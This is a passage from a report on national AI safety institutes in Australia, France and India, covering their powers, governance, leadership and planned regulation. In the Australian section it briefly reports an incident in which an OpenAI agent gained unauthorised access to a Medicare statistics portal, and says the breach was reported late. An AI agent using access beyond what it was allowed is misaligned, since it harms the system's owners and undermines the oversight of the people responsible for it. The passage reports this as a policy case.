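He also said that the institute was testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month, but he didn't name the models or give any results. Agreements signed in May give it access to the methods and expertise of the British and Canadian institutes. The Australian AI Safety Institute also has memorandums with frontier AI companies and works with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency.

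### Advice without enforcement powers

Some early coverage overstated the institute's role. Information Age reported in November 2025 that the institute would ensure AI companies complied with Australian law. The mistake probably came from the government's own announcement, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, in which Ayres and Charlton promised that the institute would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law".

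The National AI Plan, published a week later, described the institute's role more carefully. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, assigns the institute to support existing regulators with independent advice, while those regulators deal with the companies. Charlton said in July that the institute works with regulators "without being a regulator itself".

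Some critics saw this as the problem. The government had dropped its plans for a dedicated AI law and an independent regulator, leaving a body inside government with "no real powers", wrote CW in *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI*. CW is evidently Cam Wilson, since the newsletter introduces the writer's own report on the appointment.

The government answered that AI is used in every sector and that each sector already has a regulator that understands it. A medicines regulator can judge an AI diagnostic tool better than a new general office could, and it can act under existing laws. Charlton described the result as "faster rules" rather than fewer rules.

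This works well for a medical device, but less well for a general-purpose model that belongs to no sector. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* accepts that the medicines and aviation regulators are the right ones for their fields, but objects that nobody is responsible for general-purpose AI. Its main example is cyberattacks by frontier models.

### The regulator planned in November 2026

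By then, the government itself had suffered such an attack. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The information was not sensitive personal data, but OpenAI took about three months to report the breach, and did so by emailing a general public inbox.

On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a separate AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists six duties for AI companies:

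- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and reduce major risks from their models
- tell the government about cybersecurity incidents
- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- adapt as standards and technology change

Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that Albanese also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. One was to consider criminal penalties for the worst failures to comply. Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) reported another proposal, to create a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm.

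The government has therefore accepted much of its critics' case about general-purpose AI but left the institute's powers unchanged. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the regulator would enforce the rules and work alongside the institute on technical oversight. The duty to allow independent assessment could help Conroy most. The institute now relies on agreements with companies, and a legal duty would give it a stronger claim to test their models if the government chose it as an assessor.

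None of this is law yet. The government was still drafting the bills in November, although So described the regulator as already established. In July, Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would draft the wider standards, and that the government expected to bring them to parliament in early 2027.

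## France and India: institutes steered by other bodies

India announced its institute on 30 January 2025 and France announced its own the next day. Neither appointed a director. In France, two government bodies steer the institute and four others do its work. India chose to coordinate universities and other partners through an existing government programme, and by October 2026 it had not formally set up the institute.

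### The six bodies behind INESIA

INESIA is a joint programme without legal personality, so it cannot employ anyone, own equipment or sign a contract in its own name. If a developer agreed to let it test an unreleased model, one of its members or another part of the state would have to sign the agreement. The design was deliberate. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) explained that the institute's purpose was to bring together existing specialist bodies.

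| Body | Part in INESIA | Usual work | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGDSN | Steers | Coordinates defence and security policy | Prime minister |
| DGE | Steers | Supports French industry | Economy ministry |
| ANSSI | Member | Protects the state and vital companies from cyberattacks | SGDSN |
| PEReN | Member | Analyses digital platforms for regulators | DGE, for its administration |
| Inria | Member | Researches computer science | Research and industry ministries |
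| LNE | Member | Measures and tests products | Industry ministry |

The two steering bodies have different aims, and only the prime minister has authority over both. INESIA has no director who could settle disagreements. If testers found a serious weakness in a French company's model, for example, the SGDSN might want to keep it secret, the DGE might worry about the company's sales, and researchers at Inria might want to publish it.

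Nicolas Roche, a diplomat and former ambassador to Iran, headed the SGDSN in November 2026. When INESIA opened, Stéphane Bouillon held that post and Thomas Courbe headed the DGE. Both posts cover far more than AI, and INESIA has no publicly known coordinator beneath them. Agnès Delaborde, an AI evaluation specialist at LNE, has spoken for the institute abroad but does not run it.

### INESIA's missions and output

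Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI, opened the institute days before France hosted an international AI summit. Indiplomacy quoted her as saying it would "help us to understand intelligence models to build trust". Its missions are to evaluate how reliable AI models are and how well they perform, to make advanced models secure, and to support regulation. France 2030, the state's investment plan, backs the work.

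By February 2025 LNE had specialised in measuring AI for more than 15 years and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations of systems for language, images and robotics. Much of that work predates today's general-purpose models, so it is better evidence of LNE's skill in designing tests than of its knowledge of frontier risks. LNE also offers services to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, so it could end up helping the state regulate its own customers.

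ANSSI has many other duties. Its report on 2025 covers work on European cybersecurity rules, technical recommendations and trusted products (ANSSI, 2026). ANSSI's director general, Vincent Strubel, says the agency must also plan for growing numbers of software vulnerabilities and the risk of losing access to foreign technology. By August 2026 it was in heavy demand to assess systems containing AI and was looking for a contractor to give a second opinion on its approach to future evaluations, according to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026). Seeking outside criticism before settling on a method is sensible, but it means that one of the institute's main members was still working out how to evaluate AI a year and a half after INESIA's launch.

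In October 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). This is Inria's own programme, so the sum is not a budget for INESIA.

INESIA had already advised the international network on testing with limited resources. On 7 December 2026 it published the first batch of its own work. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) presented the publication as part of an attempt to gain influence through AI safety, since France is far behind the United States and China in building models.

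### The Paris meeting of November 2026

A month earlier, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron had met with about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers at the Élysée Palace and by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reported that eight countries were represented. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration signed by France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain.

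Ten AI companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part.

The first commitment in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would build on existing frameworks and include shared technical standards and testing tools. Macron also wanted evaluations to be independent and public, governments and companies to share warnings after serious incidents, and developers to take more responsibility.

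The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but the signatories set no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak. The criticism is fair because, without an agreed limit, a company can let outsiders test a model, receive an alarming result and release the model anyway.

It is unclear whether INESIA took part. According to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), Macron called the meeting under an initiative named Global Tech Thinkers, which suggests that the president's office was in charge. The promised framework overlaps with INESIA's first mission, so the institute's members would be the obvious people to do France's share of the technical work.

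### India's hub and its partners

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the Indian institute as a "hub and spoke" arrangement, in which a small central office hands out work to universities and other partners. The hub is the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees (roughly US$1.25 billion) over five years. Most of the money is for computing power, Indian models and start-ups, and safety is one of the mission's seven strands.

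The mission chose its first eight safety projects in 2024, before Vaishnaw announced the institute, and added five in 2025. In the first group, IIT Jodhpur works on making models forget data, NIT Raipur on reducing bias, and the non-profit Civic Data Lab on tools for auditing algorithms. The second group deals more with misuse. IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras are building a system to detect deepfakes, and IIT Kharagpur is working on faked voices. Another team is developing attacks on language models to find their weaknesses.

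These projects suit each partner's strengths, and several address harms that Indians already face. But a programme for testing frontier models before release would need a team with secure computers, agreements with developers and the authority to decide what to test first, and separate grants do not provide these.

Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, chaired the committee that drafted the India AI Governance Guidelines, which the technology ministry published in November 2025. Under the guidelines, a governance group coordinates policy across government, a committee of experts advises the group, and the safety institute does the technical work. The institute's tasks include researching risks, developing tests, helping to draft standards and working with similar bodies abroad. Existing regulators would enforce existing laws, since the committee saw no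 need for a separate AI law yet.

### A change of leadership at the IndiaAI Mission

The Indian institute has no documented head, so the nearest equivalent is the mission's chief executive. Abhishek Singh, a career civil servant and senior official in the technology ministry, held that post until the government transferred him on 31 March 2026, about six weeks after India hosted the AI Impact Summit. He had also run the National Informatics Centre, which provides the government's computer systems.

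Saurabh Vijay took over in June. He came to the mission as chief executive of the authority that runs Aadhaar, the biometric identity system used by more than a billion people. That job involves protecting their sensitive data, which is useful preparation for some of the mission's safety work but not for judging what a frontier model can do.

Sudeep Shrivastava became chief operating officer the same month and has spoken publicly about safety. In October he called for India to have a place in international talks on safety rules, but he stressed India's influence abroad more than any particular danger. Neither he nor Vijay works only on safety. Both must also deliver the chips, models and start-up support that take up most of the mission's budget.

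### Whether an institute needs its own head

The best argument for the French and Indian approach is that specialists are scarce. A new institute in Paris would have had to recruit many of its testers from ANSSI, Inria and LNE, weakening all three. LNE, an interested party as a member of INESIA, called the institute's creation "a decisive step" because it gave structure to French research on AI evaluation. India's expertise and its knowledge of the country's languages are spread over many universities, which makes a single large laboratory less attractive there too.

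But an institute can use existing expertise and still have a head. Singapore turned a university centre into its institute and kept the centre's director. Japan's institute draws on a dozen ministries and agencies, and Akiko Murakami chairs its steering committee. France could also appoint a director without moving any researchers.

A director would not solve every problem, since Japan's institute has one and still complains that its layers of governance slow it down. It is also unclear whether the lack of a director delayed INESIA's publications. INESIA took 22 months to publish its first batch of work, while Korea's institute, which has a full-time director and its own staff, took about 19 months to publish a detailed report.

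The stronger reason to appoint one is accountability. Opecst, the French parliament's science office, held a public hearing on AI in April, recorded in *Où va l'IA ?* (2026). If Opecst's members wanted to know why INESIA had not tested a particular model, or had kept a result secret, they would have to choose which of six bodies to ask, and each could reasonably refer them to another. A foreign institute or an AI company faces a similar problem when it wants a quick decision.

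The drawback is clearer in India, where the government had still not constituted the institute more than 20 months after the announcement. The lack of a head may be a result of this delay rather than its cause, since an institute that does not formally exist has no post to fill. Even so, the government could name someone now to set it up, hire its first staff and negotiate with developers. Those tasks currently fall to officials who also run a much larger programme.
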